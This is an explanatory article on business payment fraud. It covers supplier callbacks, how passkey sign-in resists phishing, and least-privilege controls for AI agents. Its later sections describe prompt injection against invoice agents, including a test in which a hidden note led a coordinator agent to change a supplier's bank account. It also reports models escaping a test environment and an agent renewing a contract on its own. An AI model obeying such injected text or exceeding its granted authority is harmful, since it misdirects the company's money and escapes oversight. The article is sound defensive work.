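In each version of the example, the real supplier never asked for the change, so contacting them would expose the lie. Now suppose the manufacturer orders $480,000 of machinery from a seller that is a registered company, holds the bank account in its own name and answers its listed phone number, but never intends to deliver anything. The callback reaches the seller, who confirms the account. The name matches, and the payment code is tied to the right amount and payee. Every check passes because the seller is who it claims to be and lies only about its intention to deliver.

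RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, expects name checks to reduce redirected payments, but says the tools "were never built to catch" other frauds in which victims authorise the payment themselves. To guard against a false story, the buyer has to check it. For example, a company can pay for machinery only after its warehouse confirms that it has arrived, or place the money with a third party until then. These controls can work even when the buyer believes the seller completely, but they don't verify the seller's identity.

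Many frauds contain both kinds of lie. A thief posing as a police officer might tell a victim to move money into a "safe" account held by an accomplice, and give the victim the accomplice's real name. The name check passes because the victim enters that name, but a call to the police on their public number would expose the impostor.

The Portugal Brief reports that, under the EU's new payments regulation, a bank would normally have to refund a consumer deceived by someone impersonating that bank. A payment to someone posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser would still count as "authorised" and would not qualify for a refund under this rule. The rule only determines who bears the loss after the money has gone.

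### The voice on the line

Voice cloning raises a serious objection to callbacks, because an employee who phones the supplier must decide whether to trust the voice that answers, and this seems to bring back the judgement the procedure was meant to avoid. Reich (2026) argues in *Vendor Payment Fraud and Why Verification Keeps Failing* that a callback rests on two assumptions: that only the supplier can be reached on the number, which fails if a fraudster planted the number, and that the voice that answers belongs to the supplier, which fails if the voice is cloned.

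A well-designed callback doesn't depend on recognising the contact's voice. The contact's authority comes from the number the employee dialled and the name in the company's records. The employee should not reject a change only because the voice on the right line is unfamiliar, or approve one because an incoming caller sounds familiar. A cloned voice therefore helps only a thief who can already answer the supplier's phone. Reich reports that a Swiss entrepreneur lost several million francs after a series of calls in which fraudsters imitated a business partner's voice. Reich does not say that the entrepreneur ever rang the partner back on a known number, so the case is weak evidence against callbacks, though it is strong evidence against trusting voices.

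The objection is stronger when the call departs from the script. The person who answers may say they have replaced the usual contact. An employee who judges this claim by the person's manner is again relying on recognising deception. The rule has to cover this case, for example by keeping the change frozen until another contact already on file confirms the replacement.

Reich's criticism of the callback number itself is also sound, and he cites the security company Doppel's view that more of these frauds succeed through control of that number than through voice cloning. He proposes that the supplier's representative authenticate with a passkey or similar credential, using a product his company sells. This would defeat both a cloned voice and a planted phone number, because the thief could not produce the credential. But someone must first establish which credential belongs to the supplier.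 If a thief registers one while posing as the supplier's new accounts manager, the system will then approve the thief's requests, just as a callback does when the number on file is false.

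## How phishing-resistant sign-in works and where its guarantee ends

A thief who can sign in as the accounts clerk does not need to deceive the clerk about an invoice. Thieves often steal a sign-in by sending the victim to a lookalike website that asks for a password. Passkeys stop this even when the victim is certain that the site is genuine, because the browser, not the person, checks the web address.

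Two technical standards, together called FIDO2, govern passkeys. WebAuthn covers the exchange between a website and the browser, and the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP) covers the exchange between the browser and the authenticator, the device or program that holds the keys. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) finalised the current version of WebAuthn, Level 3, in August 2026. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) describes one procedure for registering a passkey and another for signing in with it.

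### Registering a passkey

Suppose the clerk signs in to online banking at northbank.example with a password. When the clerk asks to add a passkey, the bank's server sends the browser a challenge, which is a long, single-use random number, and the website's identifier, northbank.example.

The browser compares this identifier with the address of the page that made the request, and the clerk cannot influence the result. A page at pay.northbank.example may use that full name or the parent name northbank.example, but it may not use another organisation's name.

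The authenticator might be a chip in the clerk's laptop, a phone, a USB security key or a password manager. After the clerk provides a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch, the authenticator generates two linked keys. The private key creates digital signatures, and the public key can check those signatures but can't create them. The authenticator stores the private key under northbank.example and sends the public key to the bank through the browser. The bank's server confirms that the reply contains the challenge it sent and an address it expects, then stores the public key with the clerk's account. Someone who later steals the bank's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to sign in.

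### Signing in

The next time the clerk visits the bank, the sign-in runs as follows:

1. The server sends a new challenge.
2. The browser writes a short record, C, that contains the challenge and the page's origin (roughly, its web address). It gives the authenticator the website identifier and a hash of C, a short value that changes if anything in C changes.
3. The authenticator looks for a key that it filed under this identifier. If it has none, the attempt ends.
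4. The clerk unlocks the authenticator, which computes a signature s.
5. The server checks the signature against the public key it has on file.

The signature is

s = Sign(private key, A ‖ H(C))

where H(C) is the hash of the browser's record and ‖ means that the authenticator joins two pieces of data before signing them. A is the authenticator's own data, which includes a hash of the website identifier and a note of whether the user touched or unlocked the device. The server also checks that C contains the challenge it has just issued and an origin it expects, and that A contains the hash of its own identifier.

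WebAuthn uses origin binding, which ties the sign-in response to the web address that requested it, and enforces it at both the authenticator and the server. An authenticator that receives the wrong site identifier finds no key to sign with. If a faulty authenticator signed anyway, the signature would cover the wrong origin and the server would reject it. W3C describes the server's check as an extra layer of protection for that case.

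### Four sign-in methods on one lookalike site

Now the clerk follows a link to northbank-login.example, which belongs to a thief. The page is a perfect copy and the connection is encrypted, so the browser shows no warning. The thief is running a relay attack, in which an impostor site passes the victim's sign-in to the real site as it happens. What the thief gains depends on how the clerk signs in:

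| Method | What the clerk does | What the thief obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Types it into the fake page | The password, which works until the clerk changes it |
| Texted code | Copies the code from the phone to the fake page | A valid code, and with it a signed-in session at the real bank |
| Push approval | Taps "approve" on a genuine prompt from the bank | A signed-in session at the real bank |
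| Passkey | Tries to sign in, but has no passkey for this address | Nothing that works at the real bank |

Texted codes are hard to guess. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* calls for at least six digits and allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row, which gives a guesser about one chance in 10,000. The code must also expire within ten minutes and work only once. These rules don't hinder a relay attack, because the thief has the correct code and uses it once, within seconds.

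With a push approval, the clerk has no reason to refuse, because the prompt on their phone really comes from the bank and arrives just when they expect it.

The thief can also try to relay the passkey exchange by fetching a real challenge from the bank and passing it to the clerk's browser. A fresh challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old response, but it doesn't show who delivered the challenge. The attack fails because the browser reports the address it is actually visiting. If the fake page asks for the key for northbank.example, the browser rejects the request. The thief could persuade the clerk to create a new passkey on the fake site, but that passkey would work only there.

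### NIST's definition

In July 2025 NIST published new rules for sign-in to US government services, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). They define phishing resistance as a protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid sign-in responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in. Whether an email, a search result or something else led that person to the impostor, the protection doesn't depend on them recognising the deception.

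NIST accepts two methods of making sign-in phishing-resistant. Verifier name binding ties the response to the website's name, as WebAuthn does. Channel binding ties it to one encrypted connection by having the user's key sign a value unique to that connection. A relay attack uses two connections, one between the victim and the thief and another between the thief and the bank, so a signature made for one isn't valid on the other. US government identity cards use channel binding.

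The difference matters if the thief obtains a certificate for the bank's real name. Browsers use this digital document to confirm that they have reached the site in the address bar. If the thief had such a certificate and could also redirect the clerk's traffic, they could run a fake site that the browser accepted as northbank.example. Channel binding would still protect the sign-in, but name binding would not. NIST therefore considers channel binding more secure, although both methods qualify as phishing-resistant.

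Channel binding still has to be compulsory and precise. Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional*, studied UAF, a protocol separate from FIDO2 but published by the same industry group, the FIDO Alliance. UAF makes channel binding optional and lets a server continue when it cannot verify the binding. Its bindings also identify only one end of a connection, so the same binding can be valid for several connections. The researchers showed that an attacker could pass a server's challenge to a genuine user's device and use the device's response to sign in. They demonstrated this flaw, which is in UAF and not in WebAuthn, on an open-source UAF server from eBay that had no channel binding.

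NIST's guidelines set three levels of assurance. At the middle level, a service must offer a phishing-resistant option, but users can decline it. At the top level, users must sign in with a phishing-resistant method, using a key that cannot be copied out of its hardware. Only the top level therefore guarantees phishing resistance for every sign-in.

### Why a second channel is not enough

NIST uses "out-of-band" for sign-in methods that involve a separate device and channel, such as a texted code or an approval in a phone app. It states that out-of-band authentication "is not phishing-resistant". The person manually transfers the code between channels, and nothing in the code ties it to a particular session, so whoever receives it can use it.

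NIST still allows out-of-band sign-in at lower levels if the user copies a code between the phone and the sign-in page, in either direction. It no longer accepts compare-and-approve prompts, in which both screens show a value and the user taps to confirm that they match. Users can tap without comparing the values, and attackers have exploited this by sending repeated prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop.

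Copying a number stops an attacker who only sends prompts, because the victim can't see the number on the attacker's screen. NIST does not let services offer a short list of numbers to choose from, since a careless user who tapped one of three at random would be right a third of the time. But copying the number does not stop a relay attack, because the fake site can show the clerk the real number.

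A payment callback also uses a second channel, but unlike a push prompt or a texted code, it exposes the lie. The clerk asks the supplier whether it has changed banks, and the supplier truthfully says no. A clerk who approves a push prompt confirms that they are signing in to the bank, which is true even if a thief is in between. The supplier's answer also goes straight to the clerk, while a texted code passes through the thief's website on its way back to the bank. A more detailed prompt, such as one showing the location of the sign-in, would help only a clerk who noticed that something was wrong.

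### What the proofs establish

*Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2* (2021) gave the first mathematical proofs about FIDO2's two standards, WebAuthn and CTAP. It confirmed that sign-in with WebAuthn is secure, but established only a weak form of security for the version of CTAP then in use, and identified several design flaws. *FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2*, by Bindel, Cremers and Zhao, extended this work to later versions of both standards with a more detailed model, and examined how FIDO2 could use cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

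Proofs of this kind usually work by reduction. They show that anyone who could make the server accept a sign-in without the real key could also break one of the underlying tools, for instance by forging a digital signature. Nobody can therefore forge a sign-in as long as those tools are secure, but this guarantee holds only within the proof's model. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that formal analysis will not find programming errors, weak cryptography or the use of a protocol in an unsuitable setting.

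In practice, the protection depends on the browser, the website, the user's device and the server all behaving correctly.

Phishing-resistant sign-in depends on the browser reporting the website's address truthfully. Malicious browser extensions and malicious scripts on a page can interfere with the exchange between the website and the authenticator. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, modified Firefox to give the two a private channel that extensions and scripts cannot read. The channel blocked both kinds of attack in their tests. Websites would have to change only two or three lines of code, but browser makers would have to adopt the design first.

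**The website's own pages** must be free of hostile code. W3C warns that malicious code on any address within a passkey's scope could undo all of WebAuthn's guarantees. A passkey for northbank.example can also work on the bank's subdomains, so a neglected promo.northbank.example could endanger the payments site if the server accepts responses from there. WebAuthn Level 3 can widen the scope further by letting organisations reuse a passkey across domains, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. This is convenient for companies with several national websites, but gives them more sites to keep secure.

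**The user's device** has to be free of malware. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, reviewed known attacks and carried out two. One altered an authenticator's software so that it generated keys the attacker already knew. The other made the victim's browser trust a false certificate for the target website, which exploits the weakness of name binding described above. Both attacks required the attacker to first tamper with software or settings the victim relied on. The researchers conclude that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

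They also say that every attack they examined requires a compromised device or a nearby attacker. That is a fair summary of the attacks on passkeys themselves, but the attacks they rate as easy use the victim's password instead.

A thief's distance matters when someone signs in on a computer by scanning a QR code with a phone that holds the passkey. The thief could start a sign-in at the real bank and show its QR code on a fake page. Origin binding gives no protection here, because the thief's own browser is on the bank's site and correctly reports its address. To prevent this, the phone and the computer must also exchange a short-range radio signal when they first connect. NIST limits the range to 240 metres, the most it expects of Bluetooth. A thief in another country can't meet this requirement, but one in the same building might.

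The server has to check the challenge and the origin in each response. If it accepted old challenges, a thief could reuse a recorded response. If it ignored the origin, it would lose its protection against faulty authenticators and compromised subdomains.

### Synced and device-bound keys

A device-bound passkey stays on the device that created it. A synced passkey travels to the user's other devices through a passkey provider, such as Apple, Google or the maker of a password manager. Both give the same protection against a lookalike website, but they differ in how else a thief might obtain the key and in what happens when the user loses a phone:

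| | Device-bound | Synced |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the private key | One device, often in protected hardware | Several devices, through a provider |
| What a thief could attack | That device | Any of the devices, or the provider account |
| After the loss of a device | The user needs a second key or account recovery | The key is still on the other devices |
| Highest NIST level | Top, if the hardware prevents copying | Middle |

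Büttner and Gruschka (2025), in *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, compared passwords and four types of passkey on 25 possible benefits. They found that the security of synced passkeys depends mainly on the provider. Google, for example, asks for a PIN, or the screen lock of an Android device that already has access, before it copies passkeys to a new device. Some other providers ask only for a master password. If the clerk types that password into a fake page, the thief may be able to download every passkey in the account, including the one for the bank, even though the bank's own sign-in is still phishing-resistant.

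Some providers also let users share passkeys, and the owner can't reliably take one back. Büttner and Gruschka warn that a thief could trick someone into sharing a passkey with the thief's account. Origin binding doesn't prevent this, because no fake website is involved. NIST says its protections are not meant to stop people from deliberately disclosing their credentials, and the software can't distinguish a deceived user who shares a passkey from a willing one.

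Websites can set different rules for synced and device-bound passkeys because the authenticator's signed data shows whether a passkey can be backed up. A bank could accept synced passkeys for viewing a balance but require a device-bound key for releasing payments. Device-bound keys suit administrators and staff who approve payments, provided that each person registers a spare, as W3C recommends. For many other users, a synced passkey may be safer overall. Someone who loses their only device-bound key has to go through account recovery, which a thief may find easier to exploit than a well-protected passkey provider account.

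### What lies outside the guarantee

A successful passkey sign-in shows that someone controls a key the website has on file and is using it at the website's own address. Thieves can get around this without breaking the cryptography.

At enrolment, the website assumes that whoever registers a key owns the account. A thief with a stolen password may be able to sign in and register their own passkey. Berladskyy and Aßmuth note that this passkey keeps working after the victim changes the password.

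Sakimura, in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack*, argues that NIST's rules for adding credentials can allow account hijacking. Before adding a new credential, a user must sign in at the highest assurance level the account already supports or at the level of the new credential, whichever is lower. If the account has only a password, the password is enough to add the strongest kind of key. Sakimura proposes that services require a sign-in as strong as the new key, check the user's identity again, or treat the key as no stronger than the session used to add it.

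The gap is narrower than Sakimura's wording suggests, because a user who already has two-factor sign-in must use it before adding a stronger key. But an account is exposed when its user moves straight from a password to a passkey. NIST also requires the service to notify the user separately whenever someone adds a credential. The notice may help the user undo the damage, but it doesn't prevent the takeover.

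Account recovery relies on the person who reports a lost key being its owner. NIST bans email as an out-of-band sign-in method but not for sending recovery codes, so a thief who controls the clerk's mailbox may be able to intercept one. Saved recovery codes, which users keep on paper or in a file, aren't phishing-resistant either, since users can be tricked into entering them on a fake site. At some companies a help desk restores access by phone, so its staff need a callback rule like the one for supplier payments.

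A passkey fully protects an account only if nobody can sign in without it. Many websites keep the password as a fallback, so an attacker can use a fake page to claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password. Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate this attack as easy. It fails if the website always requires the passkey, either alone or after the password. W3C adds that some sign-in pages reveal which accounts have no passkey, so attackers can target those accounts.

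WebAuthn's signature does not cover the session token that a website usually gives the browser after sign-in. This token, often kept in a small file called a cookie, saves the user from signing in again on every page. The website assumes that whoever presents the token is the person who signed in, so malware that copies it from the clerk's computer can give a thief the open session without the passkey. The website can limit the damage by ending sessions early or by asking for the passkey again before a payment.

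**Permissions for malicious applications.** Many services let users connect other companies' applications to their accounts. A thief might offer the clerk an "invoice assistant" that asks for permission to read and send email. The clerk goes to the real email service, signs in with a passkey and clicks "allow". The service then gives the application its own access token, which may keep working even after the clerk replaces the passkey.

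Authentication works correctly here, but the clerk does not understand what they are authorising. Similarly, a clerk who believes the thief's email about a supplier's new account can use a passkey to sign in to the real bank and send the thief the money. The company can prevent the malicious connection without relying on the clerk's judgement by blocking all applications that an administrator has not approved and limiting the approved ones to the data they need.

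## How least privilege limits what a deceived AI agent can do

When a company connects an AI agent to its mailbox, supplier records and bank, it gives the agent working credentials for all three. A thief then doesn't need to steal a password or get past a passkey. One message to the mailbox may be enough, because the agent that reads it already has the access the thief wants. Least privilege limits the damage by restricting what the agent can do, whatever it has read.

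### Why the model cannot enforce its own limits

A language model cannot reliably distinguish its developer's rules from the text it reads, so telling it to ignore instructions in emails is not enough. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and that the same model may respond differently each time.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) use a pair of cases in *Conflux* to prove that even an agent much better at reading messages would face a limit. In two separate runs, an agent reads the sentence "Supplier 412 has moved to a new account". The finance director, who has the authority to make the change, wrote it in the first run, and a thief wrote it in the second. A fixed rule that considers only the text and the user's request must treat both cases alike, so it either lets the thief change the account or stops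 the director from doing so. Telling the cases apart requires a record of who wrote the text, and that record must come from outside the text. Real messages usually differ in some detail, so a model can often do better than this worst case, but a thief who copies a genuine message controls those details.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove a converse result. If an agent is allowed to pay either of two suppliers, its permissions cannot show which one the user wanted to pay. Permissions can rule out some actions, but the model still has to choose among the rest.

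### The confused deputy

This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes how a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Tymshare had given this one permission to write to a protected directory so that it could keep statistics there, and the billing file was in the same directory. Users could also name a file in which the compiler would save debugging information. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

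The compiler was able to open that file because it had permission that the user lacked. Hardy points out that the code was correct when written and became dangerous only when the compiler gained the extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and it held other sensitive files. The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it acted with authority from both its user and its owner and had no way to specify which one it was using.

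Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

An agent that reads a thief's email can be misused in a similar way. The thief supplies the account number, and the agent uses the company's permission to enter it in the supplier record. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same attack between agents, in which an agent with few permissions sends instructions to one with many. Agents are also harder to secure than Hardy's compiler, which misused its authority through a single feature, because an attacker who controls a model can try every tool it has, in any order. Designers therefore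 have to assume that the model will request the most harmful action available.

### Credentials for a single task

Many agents use a long-lived key that gives them access to everything their owner can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends issuing credentials for each task instead. When a user makes a request, the system creates a digital pass, called a token, that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower ones, each valid for a short time and only for a specific action at one service. A separate program stores the underlying secrets, so they never appear in the text the model reads.

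An attacker who fully controls the model can do whatever the current tokens permit until those tokens expire. They cannot get into the bank account with a token for reading the invoices mailbox, but they can pay a false invoice with a token for paying invoices. Because a payment takes seconds, expiry mainly stops the attacker from coming back later. OpenAI also warns that ending a task may leave its tokens valid, and that revoking a token does not stop work already under way, so a company needs to be able to end tasks and revoke tokens.

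### Rules on tools and their arguments

A credential often covers more actions than a task needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, add a program that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on its arguments, which are the values the agent fills in. A rule for an invoice agent might be:

allow pay_supplier when supplier is in the register and amount ≤ 10,000

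The program applies any "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks every call that matches neither. The result is the same whether a user or a thief prompted the call. An article published by O'Reilly explains why calls need a fixed format. If an agent wrote "please approve the Acme invoice" in ordinary prose, another language model would have to interpret it, and an attacker might deceive that model too.

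Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The model can propose changes as the work proceeds. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical formulas, checks whether Progent's new policy allows anything the old one did not. Any expansion needs approval, which can come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently unless the operator has set Progent to approve every expansion.

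The guarantee is only as good as the last approved policy. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the agent gets permission to send Slack messages before it has looked up the user's Slack name, and a later update restricts messages to that name. If hostile text led the model to use the attacker's name instead, the solver would accept the update because it still narrows the policy.

An attacker who controls the model can still make any call the rules allow, with any permitted arguments. The rules also don't cover the text an agent writes or the choices it makes within its task. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid options.

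### Sandboxes

Rules on tool calls don't control what happens inside a tool that runs code. An agent allowed to run a program it has written could use it to read files or contact websites. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running such code. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a sandbox's main controls are limits on the files an agent can reach and the network destinations it can contact. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

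If the sandbox works, an attacker who controls the agent can change only the files inside it and send data only to permitted destinations. But even one permitted destination may be enough to leak confidential data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send such data in a plausible message. The list of destinations also needs maintenance, because an attacker can buy a trusted web domain once it expires.

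### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

With all the controls described so far, the same model can still read the thief's email and choose the next action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs that weaken or break this connection. The strictest lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it their results. This suits a customer service agent that only has to find the right link.

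In a more flexible design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email a named address. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, but it can change what the email says.

Another design suits an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no when asked if it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but instructions in it cannot make the agent send other files to the attacker.

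Willison's dual-LLM pattern generalises this separation. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an invoice number, ordinary software stores it under a label such as $INVOICE. The privileged model can pass the label to a tool, and the software fills in the number only when the tool runs.

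CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses the same separation. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step and calls the quarantined model when a step requires it.

An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model cannot add a step to the program, but can make the model return false answers, which may determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program extracts an account number from an email and pays that account, the attacker can have the model return their own number and receive the payment. Dongol notes that an answer can also depend on any secrets in the question. If the program shows the quarantined model both a supplier's email and a confidential price list, then sends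 the model's answer to the supplier, the answer may contain the prices.

The privileged model still reads the user's request, including any hostile text pasted into it. One of the six designs reduces this risk by deleting the request from the model's context once the agent has turned it into a database query, so the request can't influence the reply.

### Tracking where data came from

To deal with false answers, CaMeL tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. (CaMeL's literature calls these tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities they describe data and do not grant access to it.) Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give this rule for payments:

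AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path". A value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source, so the rule forbids any plan that sends money when the recipient or the amount is tainted. A value computed from several inputs takes the tag of its least trusted input. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, can check such rules before the agent uses any tool, and sends a failed plan back to the model for repair. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it treats loops cautiously.

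This rule stops the payment to the thief even if the attacker controls the quarantined model, because the account number still carries the email's tag. It works equally well against a plain lie with no hidden instruction. But it would also block payment of a genuine invoice if the agent took the amount from the supplier's email, so the company would have to take the amount from a source it trusts, such as its own purchase order.

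The result depends on the tags being right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that several features of Python make it hard to give strong guarantees about how information flows through the interpreter, and recommends a language designed for security.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's system records everyone whose information influenced an action, and allows the action only if all of them have permission to take it. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report by Ben, both Ava and Ben must have permission to make that update. A supplier has no permission to edit the buyer's bank records, so the system would refuse any change to them that the supplier's email had influenced.

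A supplier has no right to make payments from the buyer's account either, so a strict version would also refuse to pay an invoice on the strength of the supplier's email. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do not claim that useful tasks will succeed. Their proof also assumes a complete record of everything that influenced the model. Their benchmark runs involved only reading data, so there is little evidence yet about how the design handles real actions.

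### Capabilities in the operating system

Every limit on an agent depends on the software that enforces it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) argues that ordinary operating systems and containers contain too much code to verify and have a long record of escapes. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only program that connected it to the outside.

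Alhindi's alternative uses seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can reach which parts of the computer. Machine-checked mathematical proofs show that a program on seL4 can read or change only what its capabilities, in Hardy's sense, allow. Alhindi put each agent and each tool in its own compartment and fixed their capabilities before the system started.

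Alhindi's main example is an accounts-payable office with five agents. One reads supplier email, another checks invoices, a third approves payments, a fourth makes them, and a coordinator divides up the work. The approval agent can use only the bank's "approve" function and the payment agent only its "pay" function, which enforces separation of duties. The kernel also identifies the calling agent to the bank, so one agent cannot pose as another.

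Kernel enforcement is the hardest of these controls to escape, because its limits hold even if the attacker replaces an agent's code with their own. But it is less precise than a rule on arguments or a check on where data came from, since a capability to send money doesn't restrict who receives it. Alhindi suggests combining these controls. The proofs cover only certain configurations of seL4, and not Alhindi's prototype, which ran on a simulated computer.

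### Dangerous combinations

Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker, but removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers a wider range of harm. It says that, within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

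- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three of Meta's properties should not work without supervision. The words "change state" matter for payment fraud because they cover an agent that reads supplier emails and edits bank details but cannot send messages. That agent has all three of Meta's properties, although it does not have the lethal trifecta.

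The rule depends on someone classifying inputs correctly. Meta suggests, for example, letting an email agent read messages only from trusted senders, but this would not help against a thief who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the internet, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol shows when such a switch comes too late. An agent that reads a hostile email and then a secret can leak the secret while it still has its sending tool. If it loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, it can still leak anything private that was already in its memory before the tool is removed. Meta's example is therefore safe only if the agent starts with nothing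 private.

Dongol proves that withdrawing the tools by the time the agent first reads untrusted content closes this gap, provided the agent never gets them back. An injected instruction then cannot leak anything that the task would not have revealed. The proof covers every tool that an injection could call, but assumes that each injected instruction triggers only one call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets. However, an agent that loses its email tool this way can't reply to the message it has just read.

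A team of agents can break Meta's rule even when each member keeps it. Alhindi's accounts office did, because text from a supplier's email could pass from agent to agent. Alhindi tested this by sending the office a genuine invoice from a supplier's usual address, with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven of those. No money went to the attacker, because the office had already approved the invoices using the old accounts, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

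Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note did not reach any agent and no account changed. This fix suits invoices because they have predictable fields, but it would not work for an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) recommends reviewing what each agent could achieve through the other agents it can influence. An agent with no access to confidential files may still be able to approve another agent's access to them. The method maps possible routes of influence, so it can flag a risky arrangement but cannot show that an attack would succeed.

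### An invoice agent with a spending cap

Suppose a company gives an agent read-only access to its invoices mailbox, purchase orders and supplier register. The agent can act only through a payment tool, which pays registered suppliers up to $10,000 at a time and $40,000 a day in total. The tool accepts a supplier number, an order number and an amount, but not a bank account number, which the payment system looks up in the register. Only employees can change the register, and they must follow the callback procedure.

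A thief now sends an email that takes complete control of the model. The outcome depends on what the thief tries:

| What the agent attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Blocked, because the agent has no tool for this |
| Pay the thief's account | Blocked, because the tool accepts only registered suppliers |
| Pay a registered supplier $480,000 | Blocked by the cap on each payment |
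| Split the $480,000 into 48 payments | Stops after four payments that day |
| Pay a registered supplier the wrong amount, or pay it twice | Succeeds, within the limits |
| Buy something unnecessary from a registered supplier | May succeed, within the limits |
| Leave a genuine invoice unpaid | Succeeds |
| Tell an employee that new bank details are already confirmed | Succeeds |

The payment system has to enforce the daily limit, because a rule that checks each call separately cannot track the day's total. The limit caps each day's loss, but losses can continue until someone notices. If nobody notices for five working days, the agent could misdirect $200,000.

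An outside thief gains nothing when the company pays an honest supplier the wrong amount, and the company can ask for the money back, but a dishonest supplier would gain from an overpayment and may have sent the email. O'Reilly's article recommends checking each payment against the company's own records instead of the figure in the email. The payment system could refuse any amount above the purchase order and any second payment for the same order. A supplier could then overcharge only if the order was wrong or the company paid for goods that never arrived.

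Unnecessary purchases are harder to prevent. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The supplier and amount may be acceptable, but the company never gave the agent authority to enter into a contract. Requiring an existing order for every payment would stop this renewal if the agent cannot create orders.

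The last row of the table matters most. If the employee can skip the callback, the thief's account may enter the register. The agent will then pay the thief without breaking any of its rules, even if nobody is controlling it any more.

### Tasks that nobody can define in advance

An invoice agent does the same job every day, but many people want an assistant for varied tasks. Ji and colleagues define least privilege as the smallest set of actions that a request requires, and acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. Nobody can list the tools the agent will need until it has read the email, so a legitimate need for more access and an attacker's demand for it would both arrive through the email.

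Permissions granted in advance also tend to be too broad. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 publicly available "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. They found that 6,590, or almost 10%, did something the user's request did not authorise or require. One skill meant to chart the user's working hours also sent the report and the user's command history to an outside recipient. Blocking such actions everywhere would also stop legitimate ones, such as sending a report when the user has asked for it.

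Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building narrower agents instead. Their recommendation is convincing for payments, where a company can define the job and mistakes are expensive, but it doesn't help someone who needs a general assistant.

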